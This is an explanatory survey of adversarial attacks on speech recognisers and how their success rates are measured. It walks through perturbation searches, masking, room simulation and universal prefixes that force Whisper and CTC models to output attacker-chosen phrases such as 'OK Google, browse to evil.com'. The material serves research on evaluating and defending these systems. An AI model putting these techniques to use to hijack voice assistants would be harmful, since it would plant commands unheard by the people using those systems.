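# How the success of adversarial attacks is measured in speech recognition and other areas of AI

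## Adversarial attacks and the systems they target

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an AI system's input that causes a wrong output, or an output the attacker has chosen. Stickers on a stop sign can lead an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Faint noise mixed into a song can make a voice assistant carry out a command that listeners don't notice. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of counted cases in which the attack meets its stated success condition. A rate of 90% can mean quite different things in different papers. This is especially clear in speech recognition, where a transcript can be wrong in one word or in all of them, and an attack that works on a sound file may fail when played across a room.

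*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces adversarial attacks back to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that altered messages could defeat simple spam filters. In 2013 two other groups independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial inputs, and one of them showed that it worked on the neural networks then coming into use for images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first successful deception of a speech recogniser to 2015. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner reported that they could slightly distort any recording so that a recogniser transcribed it as any text they chose, with 100% success. That figure applies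 to a recogniser whose workings they knew completely and to sound files fed directly into it, not played through a loudspeaker.

### Perturbations and goals

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an original input x to get a new input, x′ = x + δ. Under the definition that Lan and colleagues use, x′ is an adversarial example if the model's output, f(x′), differs from the correct output y while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. For sound, x is a list of numbers that record air pressure over time, and δ is a list of the same length. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, three seconds of audio give the attacker 48,000 numbers to adjust. The recording that receives the perturbation is called the carrier.

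The limit ε is meant to keep listeners from noticing anything, or at least anything suspicious. It does this only roughly, because the ear is more sensitive to some changes than to others of the same size. Some attacks leave the speech itself unchanged. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) place a sound of about one second before it. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave in use, which covers both kinds of attack.

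An untargeted attack succeeds if the system produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the output the attacker chose, which for a speech recogniser is the target phrase. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) give the example of a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is anything except LOCK, but an attacker who wants OPEN succeeds only if the transcript is OPEN. Abdullah and colleagues add that CLOCK may be easier to get than OPEN, so two targeted attacks on the same recording can differ a good deal in difficulty.

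Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, provided the target phrase differs from what the speaker said. The same set of altered recordings therefore cannot score higher under the targeted condition than under the untargeted one, and it may score far lower. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on fine-tuned speech recognisers, concludes that a strong enough guarantee against untargeted attacks would also rule out targeted ones. An untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants to evade keyword search or automatic moderation, because they only need the transcript to be unreliable.

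Most early attacks on speech computed a separate perturbation for each recording. A universal attack uses one perturbation for many inputs, including inputs the attacker has never heard. *DUAP* (2026), which attacks speech and speaker recognition together, reports that Neekhara and colleagues built universal perturbations that raised speech recognisers' error rate, and that Zong and colleagues later built ones that forced a chosen transcript. Universal attacks are somewhat less effective on each recording but faster, which matters most with live speech, because nobody can compute a perturbation for a sentence the speaker has not yet finished. The success rate of a universal attack measures how widely one fixed sound works, while the success rate of an attack that computes a separate perturbation for each recording measures how often the attacker's search finds one that works.

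### Inside a speech recogniser

Abdullah and colleagues divide a speech recogniser into five stages. First, a microphone records the sound. Preprocessing then picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. Feature extraction cuts the audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and measures how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. It groups those frequencies on the mel scale, which roughly follows the uneven sensitivity of the human ear, and takes logarithms, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*), uses 25-millisecond frames, starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each with 80 numbers.

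In the fourth stage, inference, a neural network turns the features into probabilities over characters or pieces of words. Decoding turns those probabilities into a readable transcript. For a recording of "lock", the candidates might be LOCK at 90%, LOOK at 7% and LOKK at 3%. The decoder often runs a beam search, which extends several promising partial transcripts at once and keeps the best at the end. An attacker can target any of these stages. For instance, microphones pick up ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and feature extraction discards differences that a human listener would notice.

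Current recognisers differ mainly in how they turn frames into text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe two main designs. A frame-by-frame model, trained by a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), gives one symbol for every frame; a fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes a special blank symbol. Without the blank, a word like "dinner" would become "diner". Given the audio, the symbol chosen for one frame does not depend on those chosen for the others. Whisper uses the second design, the encoder-decoder. Its encoder processes up to 30 seconds of audio as a whole, and its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on the audio and the text so far. An early mistake can therefore lead to later ones. Liu and colleagues exploit this by making the decoder produce the target phrase and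 then its end-of-transcript marker, so that it stops without transcribing the speaker's real words.

Both designs are in use. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages that has a CTC version and a version with the kind of decoder found in large language models. Other recent systems attach a speech encoder to a language model already trained on text. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) cites Qwen3-ASR as an example.

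Systems that transcribe speech have vastly more possible outputs than an image classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, 1,000 in the widely used ImageNet test. For example, a CTC model might have 29 symbols, including a blank, and output one symbol for every 20-millisecond frame. Three seconds of audio make 150 frames and 29¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of symbols, about 10²¹⁹. Many of these collapse to the same transcript, but every string of 75 characters is still reachable, since a blank can follow each character. There are 28⁷⁵ such strings, more than 10¹⁰⁸, and each further second of audio multiplies that number by about 10³⁶. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the number of sensible sentences also grows exponentially with length. A long target phrase will therefore practically never appear by accident, whereas a random guess would hit a chosen ImageNet label once in a thousand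 tries on average. An untargeted attack can succeed very easily, because a single wrong letter may be enough.

Speaker recognition systems share the first four stages but stop before decoding, because they recognize a person rather than transcribe speech. A speaker identification system determines which of its enrolled speakers is talking. A speaker verification system receives a voice and a claimed identity and outputs yes or no. Lan and colleagues count every attack on verification as targeted because, with only two possible outputs, the wrong one is always the one the attacker wants.

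### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the limits the attacker works under. Abdullah and colleagues define four levels of knowledge, based on which of five things the attacker has information about: the task (including the training data), preprocessing, feature extraction, inference and decoding.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Example from the 2020 survey |
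|---|---|---|
| White-box | All five | Open-source recognisers such as Kaldi |
| Grey-box | Some of the five | Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition, with public information on its task and feature extraction |
| Black-box | Only the task | Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri |
| No-box | None of the five | A telephone surveillance system |

The no-box attacker is a caller who knows only that some system will transcribe the call. The caller cannot test anything on that system beforehand and never sees a transcript.

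NIST's taxonomy has three levels, and its black-box level covers attackers with minimal or no knowledge of the system, so it includes Abdullah and colleagues' no-box case. Black-box attacks also differ in how the attacker uses the target system. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a black-box attack in which the attacker has full access to a public surrogate model and never runs the target system while preparing the audio. Another black-box attacker may send the target hundreds of queries and adjust the sound after each reply. Abdullah and colleagues therefore record the number of queries separately from the attacker's knowledge. They also record whether the system returns only its final transcript or includes the probabilities.

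The strength of an attack has two meanings in this literature. Abdullah and colleagues call an attack stronger when it needs less knowledge. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) calls the white-box setting the most powerful threat model because it gives the attacker the most to work with. It treats white-box results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve, since commercial systems rarely expose their internals. That bound is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong. Vassilev and colleagues point to a history of defences that researchers tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke, so a low white-box success rate may just mean that the attack was weak. The white-box setting can also be realistic. Whisper's weights are public, and Liu and colleagues argue that such open models closely resemble the systems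 that companies deploy, or are the same systems.

### Word error rate and attack success rate

The usual measure of a speech recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. It compares the transcript with a reference text, finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

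Suppose somebody says "open the front door" and the recogniser returns "open a front". The transcript has one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("door"). Two errors in four spoken words give a word error rate of 0.5. Insertions can push the rate above 1. If the speaker says "stop" and the recogniser returns "start the car", one substitution and two insertions against a single spoken word give a rate of 3. Liu and colleagues report an average word error rate of 1.18 for their untargeted attack.

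Word error rate treats all words alike, so losing "the" counts as much as losing "door". It also penalises harmless differences of style, such as "I'm" for "I am". Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut Whisper's word error rate by up to 50% on several datasets. If an attack counts as successful whenever the word error rate is above zero, some successes will come from formatting, unless the researchers standardise the text first, and others will come from the system's ordinary mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin give a word error rate of about 11% for recorded meetings with good systems of 2023 and 2024. If those errors were independent, about 69% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one without any attack. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but not negligible.

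The plainest definition of attack success rate comes from the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a collection kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development:

attack success rate = successful attacks / total attempts × 100%

The catalogue abbreviates attack success rate to "ASR", which is also the standard abbreviation for automatic speech recognition. Papers on attacks against speech recognisers need both terms and avoid the clash in different ways. Liu and colleagues use "ASR-Suc" for the success rate. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) uses "SRoA", for success rate of attack. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) uses "SRoA" for nearly the opposite quantity. It concerns audio puzzles meant to tell people from bots. The puzzle's designer adds the perturbation, and the bot's speech recogniser is the attacker.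 If the perturbation fools the recogniser on 95 clips out of 100, the success rate of attack is 5%.

The formula does not specify what counts as a success or what the number of successes is divided by. A success may be any error, or only an exact match with the target phrase. The denominator also varies. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) divides by the number of recordings in the test set. The zero-query study divides by ten commands, and counts a command as a success if at least one of its altered recordings works. If an attacker makes five recordings for each of ten commands and exactly one recording per command works, the success rate is 100% by commands and 20% by recordings.

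## From a sound clip to the attacker's chosen transcript

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser goes through seven stages and can fail at any of them. The attacker chooses a carrier and a target phrase, sets a limit on the perturbation, and searches for a perturbation within it. If the sound has to cross a room or a telephone line, the attacker also allows for the distortion this causes. The sound then reaches the recogniser, the recogniser decodes it, and somebody compares the transcript with the target phrase. An attack success rate counts only the result of this comparison, so finding out why an attack failed requires records from the earlier stages.

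| Stage | What can fail | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing carrier and target phrase | The recording is too short for the phrase | Number of pairs, their lengths, how the researchers drew them |
| Setting the limit | No perturbation within the limit works | The measure of size and its value |
| Searching | The search stalls or runs out of steps | Step of the first success, step of the best success, restarts |
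| Allowing for the channel | Simulated distortions differ from real ones | Which distortions, and how many the perturbation must survive |
| Delivery | Noise, compression or a short delay destroys the effect | File, telephone or air; devices; number of playbacks |
| Decoding | The system decodes differently from the one used in the search | Decoder, model version, numerical precision |
| Comparison | The transcript is close to the target phrase but not identical | Exact match, or word error rate against the target phrase |

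The attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples* illustrates these stages well because Carlini and Wagner described each of their choices, and many later attacks start from those choices. They attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source CTC recogniser that was among the best in 2018. Recognisers have changed a great deal since then, but the attack still works. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran it on four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper. When nothing changed between the search and the test, they got the exact target phrase from at least 92% of recordings, and usually from all of them.

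### The recording, the phrase and the limit

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, and drew ten incorrect transcriptions at random for each, which made 1,000 pairs of recording and target phrase. They drew only phrases that DeepSpeech could in theory produce from the recording. "Open the front door", for example, has 19 characters including spaces, and DeepSpeech needs a blank to separate the two o's in "door". It outputs one character or blank per frame, at 50 frames a second, so the phrase takes at least 20 frames, or 0.4 seconds. A perturbation that doesn't lengthen the recording can't produce the phrase from a shorter one.

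Other researchers have further restricted which target phrases they pair with which recordings. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, gave each recording a target phrase about as long as its original transcript, because they considered it unrealistic to turn ten spoken words into twenty. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, found that errors rose when the target phrase had more speech sounds per second of audio. In one of their tests, they picked a different recording whenever a pair needed more than six sounds a second. This is reasonable, since a real attacker can also pick a long enough recording, but the resulting success rate leaves out pairs that don't suit the attack instead of counting them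 as failures.

The attacker also needs a measure of how large the perturbation is. Carlini and Wagner used decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale of loudness, and compared the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the carrier:

dB(x) = max over i of 20 · log₁₀|xᵢ|

dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The result is negative whenever the perturbation is quieter than the carrier. A result of x dB corresponds to an amplitude ratio of 10^(x/20). At −31 dB the ratio is about 0.028, so the perturbation peaks at 2.8% of the carrier's peak amplitude. At −20 dB it peaks at 10%, and each further drop of 6 dB roughly halves that percentage.

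This measure is easy to compute, but it depends only on peaks. If a door slams during the recording, the carrier's peak rises and the same perturbation scores as quieter, although a listener would hear it just as well in the pauses between words. Carlini and Wagner conceded that the measure might not be perfect but argued that a small enough perturbation would escape notice anyway.

### Searching for the perturbation

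Ideally, the attacker would find the quietest δ for which the recogniser's transcript, C(x + δ), equals the target phrase t. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each audio sample would affect some number, adjusts all the samples slightly to lower that number, and repeats. Gradient descent can't work on the transcript directly, because the transcript jumps from one string of letters to another and so doesn't show which way to adjust the samples. The attacker therefore needs a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the target phrase becomes more probable.

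Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss, with which developers train recognisers like DeepSpeech in the first place. Many sequences of symbols reduce to the same phrase. Suppose the phrase is "hi", the recording has three frames, and a dash stands for the blank. Five sequences reduce to "hi": hhi, hii, hi–, h–i and –hi. Each is called an alignment. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all its alignments:

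Pr(p | y) = Σ over alignments π of p: y¹(π₁) · y²(π₂) · … · yᴺ(π_N)

CTC loss = −log Pr(p | y)

Here yⁱ(s) is the probability of symbol s in frame i, and N is the number of frames. Hannun (2017) explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that developers have recordings and their transcripts but don't know which letter belongs to which moment of the audio. Summing over alignments makes that knowledge unnecessary, so an attacker doesn't have to decide in advance where in the recording each letter of the target phrase should go. The number of alignments grows exponentially with length, but an algorithm that reuses partial sums computes the total quickly.

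A loss of zero would mean that the target phrase has probability 1, so the recogniser would certainly output it. The attack can succeed before the loss reaches zero, because a phrase can be the most probable one while its own probability is still low. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript already matched the target phrase once the loss fell below 10. The loss is therefore only a guide for the search, and the attack succeeds when the recogniser outputs the target phrase.

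Their search solved this problem:

minimise |δ|² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The first term, the sum of the squared samples of δ, keeps the perturbation small overall. The weight c sets how much the target phrase matters compared with quietness, and τ caps the peak. Carlini and Wagner began with a high cap. Each time the search found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the cap and continued from there, until it found no more. They avoided minimising the peak directly because such a search tends to swing back and forth around a solution without settling. Each search ran for at most 5,000 steps.

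The search succeeded for all 1,000 pairs, and Carlini and Wagner counted only character-for-character matches as successes. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −45 to −15 dB (about 0.6% to 18% of the carrier's peak).

That spread matters more than the 100%. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) classes the attack as unbounded, because it sets no fixed limit on the size of δ, and treats the noise level it reaches as the most interesting result. If a pair is difficult, the attack doesn't fail but ends with a louder perturbation. Had Carlini and Wagner fixed the cap at −31 dB in advance, perhaps half of the pairs would have counted as failures. Their other experiments show how much the loudness depends on the task:

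| Carrier | Target phrase | Perturbation | Share of carrier's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Random incorrect transcription | −31 dB (mean) | 2.8% |
| Speech | Text at the maximum of 50 characters a second | −18 dB (mean) | 13% |
| Five seconds of classical music | Phrase from Common Voice | −20 dB (mean) | 10% |
| Speech | Silence (an empty transcript) | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer speech was easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner explain the second finding using the result for silence, where suppressing sounds took little distortion. A long recording already contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that nearly spell the target phrase. In a short recording, the attacker has to create new sounds.

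Successful attacks can also differ in how much effort they take. Schönherr and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's algorithm often fails to converge and needs several fresh starts. A success rate counted by pairs does not show those failed runs. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) gives a fuller record, logging which pass of the search first fooled the recogniser, which pass produced the best perturbation, how loud the noise was relative to the carrier, and the highest and lowest values of the perturbation.

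Carlini and Wagner also tried the fast gradient sign method, a weaker, single-step search that works well on images. It could produce wrong transcripts but not the attacker's chosen ones, because recognisers respond to sound too nonlinearly for one step to reach a very different phrase.

### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

A cap on the perturbation's peak allows the same amplitude at every moment and every frequency. But a loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sound that listeners would not hear, and an attacker can use it to decide where to put the perturbation.

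Qin and colleagues calculated a masking threshold from the carrier. They cut the sound into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, and found the loud peaks in the spectrum of each window. For each peak they estimated how far it drowns out its neighbours, and they combined these effects with the faintest sound that people can hear in silence. This gave a threshold θ(k) for every frequency k. They then added a second loss:

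masking loss = average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the power of the perturbation at frequency k, in decibels. Anything below the threshold costs nothing, and anything above it costs in proportion to the excess.

Minimising both losses from the start proved difficult. Qin and colleagues therefore first ran a search much like Carlini and Wagner's, with a shrinking cap, and then removed the cap and added the masking loss with a small weight. Every 20 steps they raised the weight if the transcript matched the target phrase, and every 50 steps they lowered it if the transcript did not match. The finished perturbation may have a higher peak than one of Carlini and Wagner's and still be harder to hear, as listening tests confirmed. Ranking the two by peak can therefore give the wrong order of audibility.

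Schönherr and colleagues applied the same idea to Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, with thresholds taken from MP3 compression. They scaled each step of the search instead of adding a loss, so that each frequency could change only by the amount remaining below its threshold. They also let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set tolerance in decibels. The constraint made the attack less accurate, raising the word error rate between transcript and target phrase from 1.4% without thresholds to 64% with thresholds and a tolerance of 20 dB.

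They recovered part of that by choosing a better alignment. Kaldi's design required them to aim at one sequence of speech sounds, and at first they spread the target phrase evenly over the recording. Using an algorithm that looks for where the target's sounds best fit the existing audio lowered the error to 36% and also reduced the audible noise.

### Allowing for the room

Perturbations only just large enough to produce the chosen transcript are fragile. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise broke theirs, even when it was faint enough for the recogniser to still transcribe normal speech correctly. MP3 compression and playback through a loudspeaker also broke them. Abdullah and colleagues list further losses on telephone lines, where compression, missing packets and uneven delays alter the sound.

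A perturbation can survive distortion if the search for it includes that distortion. Carlini and Wagner did this for noise and for MP3 compression. The perturbations then survived, but they were about 10 dB louder for noise and 15 dB louder for MP3 compression, or roughly 3 and 6 times the amplitude. Carlini and Wagner left playback over the air as an open problem.

Qin and colleagues took it up by simulating rooms. In a room, a microphone picks up the direct sound followed by many weaker, delayed copies reflected from the walls. A list of those delays and strengths, the room impulse response r, describes the whole effect, and a standard operation called convolution (written ∗) applies it to any sound. The attacker doesn't know the room but assumes some range of sizes, positions and echo times, and minimises the average loss over that range:

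minimise the average over rooms r of loss(f((x + δ) ∗ r), t), subject to a cap on the peak of δ

Qin and colleagues approximated this average by drawing one random room at each step and adjusting δ for it. Over thousands of steps, the adjustments that help in most rooms add up while the others cancel out. They first accepted a perturbation that worked in a single random room, then raised the cap somewhat and accepted a perturbation only if it worked in every room in a random set. A third version added the masking loss. They tested the results in simulated rooms that the search had not used, but did not get the attack to work fully over the air.

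*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) reports a small experiment that combined these methods against a CTC recogniser and played the results through a loudspeaker. Every step of the search ran the sound through more than 700 simulated rooms and summed the losses. The search also filtered out frequencies that small loudspeakers and microphones lose, and added silence of random length before and after the sound. Protopopov played each finished sound ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop and counted exact matches with the chosen transcript. With everything included, four of the ten playbacks succeeded. Two succeeded without the frequency filter, one without the random silences, and none without the simulated rooms.

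With one sound per setting and ten playbacks of each, the difference between four and two could easily be chance. The evidence for the simulated rooms is stronger, because the word error rate rose from 0.09 to 0.87 without them. Masking also seemed to help, which surprised Protopopov. With all the other additions but no masking loss, no playback succeeded. However, the search with masking ran for 11.5 hours instead of one, and it had to reach the target phrase in all the rooms again each time the weight on masking went up. The longer search may well explain the improvement. The perturbation was still audible as noise.

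### Delivery and decoding

A short delay can make an attack fail even without echoes or noise. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added less than 0.05 seconds of silence to the start of four perturbed recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The resulting transcripts differed from the target phrase by up to 30 character changes. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, and the search had fitted the perturbation to those frame boundaries. The silence shifted the audio relative to them. A delay of exactly 320 or 640 samples restores the alignment.

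An attacker who plays the sound in a room can't control its timing relative to the recogniser, because the recogniser may start listening at any moment and each 2.1 centimetres of distance delays the sound by one sample. Dörr and colleagues dealt with this by padding the recording with a random amount of silence at each step of the search, and Protopopov later did the same.

The next source of failure is the decoder. A CTC recogniser should output the phrase with the highest total probability, but checking every phrase would take far too long, so it uses an approximation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and reduces the result to a phrase. Beam search adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to each of its candidate phrases.

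Greedy decoding and beam search can return different transcripts for the same recording. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, an alignment with probability 0.36, and returns an empty transcript. But three alignments give "a": "aa" (0.16), "a–" (0.24) and "–a" (0.24), where "–" is the blank. Their probabilities add up to 0.64, so beam search returns "a". If the attacker wanted an empty transcript, the same sound would succeed against greedy decoding and fail against beam search.

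*Audio Adversarial Examples* points out that minimising the CTC loss keeps changing symbols that are already correct. If the target is ABCD and the recogniser already outputs ABCX, it keeps making the A more like an A, although only the X needs to change. Carlini and Wagner replaced this loss with one that drops to zero in each frame as soon as the wanted symbol scores higher than all the others. The new loss needs a fixed alignment, which they took from a perturbation found with the CTC loss. They also gave each symbol its own weight, because some characters are harder to force than others. The mean perturbation fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, or from 2.8% to 1.3% of the carrier's peak.

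Greedy decoding requires only a narrow lead in every frame, and the new loss provides little more than that. Beam search adds up the alternatives, so a narrow lead can disappear. Carlini and Wagner guaranteed the quieter perturbations only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target phrase than to the original but did not match it exactly, which counts as a failure under their own rule. "100% at −38 dB" is therefore a smaller improvement over "100% at −31 dB" than it seems. Part of the reduction in loudness comes from giving up beam search, which Abdullah and colleagues count among the most common decoding methods.

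Even a change in how the computer rounds numbers can break an attack. Pizarro and colleagues prepared perturbations for a CTC recogniser that used 32-bit numbers, then ran the same recogniser in BF16, a coarser 16-bit format. The word error rate on normal speech rose only from 2.04% to 2.05%, but 83 of the 100 perturbed recordings no longer gave the exact target phrase. This protects only against attackers who don't anticipate the change in format. When Pizarro and colleagues searched for perturbations using all three of their number formats at once, every attack succeeded again.

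Their figures also show that which attack held up better depends on how the final transcript is compared with the target phrase. After the change of format, the attack on Whisper had fewer misses by exact match, 61 out of 100 compared with 83 for the CTC recogniser, but a higher word error rate against the target phrase, 66% compared with about 26%. Most of the attacker's words therefore still appeared in the CTC recogniser's transcripts. Averaged over the misses alone, the CTC recogniser got about three words in ten wrong, while Whisper made roughly as many errors as the target phrase has words. A likely reason is that an early mistake by Whisper's decoder leads to later ones.

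### Prefixes that work on unknown speech

The attacks above all start from a known carrier, but a universal attack does not need one. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a universal attack from a 0.64-second sound that the attacker places before the speech. They chose the sound that made Whisper most likely, across a set of training recordings, to output its end-of-transcript marker first, which leaves the transcript empty.

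Raina and colleagues computed one prefix for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested it on recordings that the search had not used. It silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of them, while a random sound of the same length silenced none. In this attack, the attacker chooses training recordings instead of a carrier, and a prefix may work on those recordings but not on others. A success rate for a prefix is therefore informative only if the researchers kept the training and test recordings apart. The carrier still has some influence. For the two versions that they examined, the recordings that resisted the prefix had normal transcripts between two and a half and just over four times as long as those of the other recordings.

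Attackers can use the same method for other goals. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes a prefix that makes Whisper translate speech when its user has set it to transcribe, and *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extends such prefixes to language models that take speech as input. By 2026, Liu and colleagues could use a prefix to make CTC recognisers, as well as Whisper, output a whole target phrase.

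## What counts as success against speech systems

Suppose an attacker wants a voice assistant to transcribe "unlock the front door", and the carrier is a recording of somebody asking "what time is it". The attacker makes five perturbed copies of the carrier, and the recogniser returns five different transcripts:

| Transcript | Errors against the target phrase | Word error rate against the target phrase | Word error rate against the spoken words |
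|---|---|---|---|
| unlock the front door | None | 0 | 1.00 |
| unlock the front doors | One substitution | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| unlock front door | One deletion | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| on lock the front door | One substitution, one insertion | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| what time is it | Four substitutions | 1.00 | 0 |

From these five transcripts, researchers could report any of the following results:

| Measure | Result |
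|---|---|
| Transcript matches the target phrase exactly | 20% |
| Transcript begins with the target phrase | 20% comparing whole words, 40% comparing letters |
| Word error rate against the target phrase is at most 0.25 | 60% |
| Transcript differs from the spoken words | 80% |
| Transcript is empty | 0% |
| The door unlocks | Between 0% and 80%, depending on the assistant |
| Mean word error rate against the target phrase | 0.40 (lower is better for the attacker) |
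| Mean word error rate against the spoken words | 0.85 (higher is better for the attacker) |

Exact match is the strictest test of the text, and anyone can check it. It gives no credit for near misses, so if the target is "unlock the front door", a transcript of "unlock front door" counts the same as an attack with no effect. Like word error rate, it also depends on formatting, so "Okay, Google" doesn't match "OK Google" unless the researchers standardise both texts.

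Accepting a word error rate of up to 0.25 counts near misses as successes, but word error rate ignores meaning. If the target phrase is "unlock the front door", then "lock the front door" and "unlock the back door" would both pass, since each differs from it by one word in four. "On lock the front door" would fail because it has two word errors, although it sounds almost the same as the target and differs from it by only two characters.

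The mean word error rate against the target phrase needs no cut-off, but it doesn't show how many attacks worked. Three perfect transcripts and two unchanged ones would also average 0.40, but their exact-match rate would be 60% instead of 20%. The reference text matters even more, because a word error rate of 1.0 against the spoken words is usually a very good result for an untargeted attack, while the same rate against the target phrase means the attacker got none of the words they wanted.

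### Inserting a phrase, replacing a transcript, or ruining it

Liu and colleagues used a separate measure of success for each of three goals in GhostPrefix, their attack that adds a short sound before the speech. In the prompted mode, the attacker adds a phrase to the transcript before the speaker's own words. In the targeted mode, the phrase replaces the whole transcript. In the untargeted mode, the attacker only wants to make the transcript useless.

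| Mode | Measure | Models tested with files | Result with files | Result over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Transcript begins with the phrase | 13 | 97.6% | 91.5% (3 models) |
| Targeted | Transcript matches the phrase exactly | 8 | 93.4% | 89.5% (2 models) |
| Untargeted | Mean word error rate | 8 | 1.18 | Not tested |

The 13 models are six versions of Whisper, three of the CTC recogniser wav2vec 2.0, and four from Omnilingual ASR, two of which use CTC and two a decoder like a language model's. Liu and colleagues tested the five CTC models only in the prompted mode. A CTC model chooses each symbol separately, so a sound at the start has little hold over the rest of the transcript. The 93.4% therefore covers only the designs most open to this kind of takeover. Within that group, success ranged from 83.9% on Whisper large-v3 to 99.6% on Whisper small. (The eight published rates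 average 94.4%, slightly more than the 93.4% in the paper's text.)

For the tests with files, Liu and colleagues made one prefix per model and mode, 29 in all. They searched for the prefixes using one part of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, and tested them on another. Every prompted prefix had to produce "Give me a wrong answer", and every targeted prefix "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The success rates cover many recordings but only one phrase per mode, so they don't show how much they vary with the phrase.

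In the prompted mode, the attacker wants the speaker's question to remain readable, but a check of only the start of the transcript would count "give me a wrong answer" followed by gibberish as a success. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the inserted phrase and calculated the word error rate of the rest. They used the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording as the reference, so its ordinary mistakes don't count against the attack. If the clean transcript is "what time is it", the output "give me a wrong answer what time is it" scores 0, and the same output without the final "it" scores 0.25.

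This second measure averaged about 0.08, which Liu and colleagues describe as leaving the rest of the transcript largely undisturbed. That is true of the seven models outside the Whisper family, which averaged 0.03. But the six Whisper models averaged 0.15, and the figure for Whisper large-v3-turbo was 0.21, or roughly one word in five.

Liu and colleagues also tested prefixes of different lengths. With a one-second prefix, 98.7% of Whisper base's transcripts began with the phrase, but the "transcription success rate" was only 34.6%. On the smallest wav2vec model, the two figures were 94.2% and 46.1%. They don't define the second rate, but it is probably the share of recordings in which the rest of the transcript also came out unchanged. If so, an attacker who needs the phrase inserted and every other word intact succeeds about a third to half of the time on these two models. Prefixes of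 a quarter of a second almost never worked.

Over the air, Liu and colleagues played the prefix from a portable loudspeaker next to a laptop, at 20 centimetres for the prompted mode and 10 for the targeted mode. They used an office, a flat with a loud air conditioner, and a car. For each model indoors, they made 100 recordings in the prompted mode (five phrases, two samples of speech, ten playbacks each) and 60 in the targeted mode, which had three phrases. In the car they made 30 for each model, mode and driving state. The car on the road was the hardest setting:

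| Setting (average noise) | Prompted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Office (42 dB) | 91–95% | 90–97% |
| Flat (60 dB) | 84–92% | 85–92% |
| Car, engine off (46 dB) | 97–100% | 97% |
| Car, idling (50 dB) | 97–100% | 93% |
| Car, cruising (66 dB) | 77–83% | 73% |

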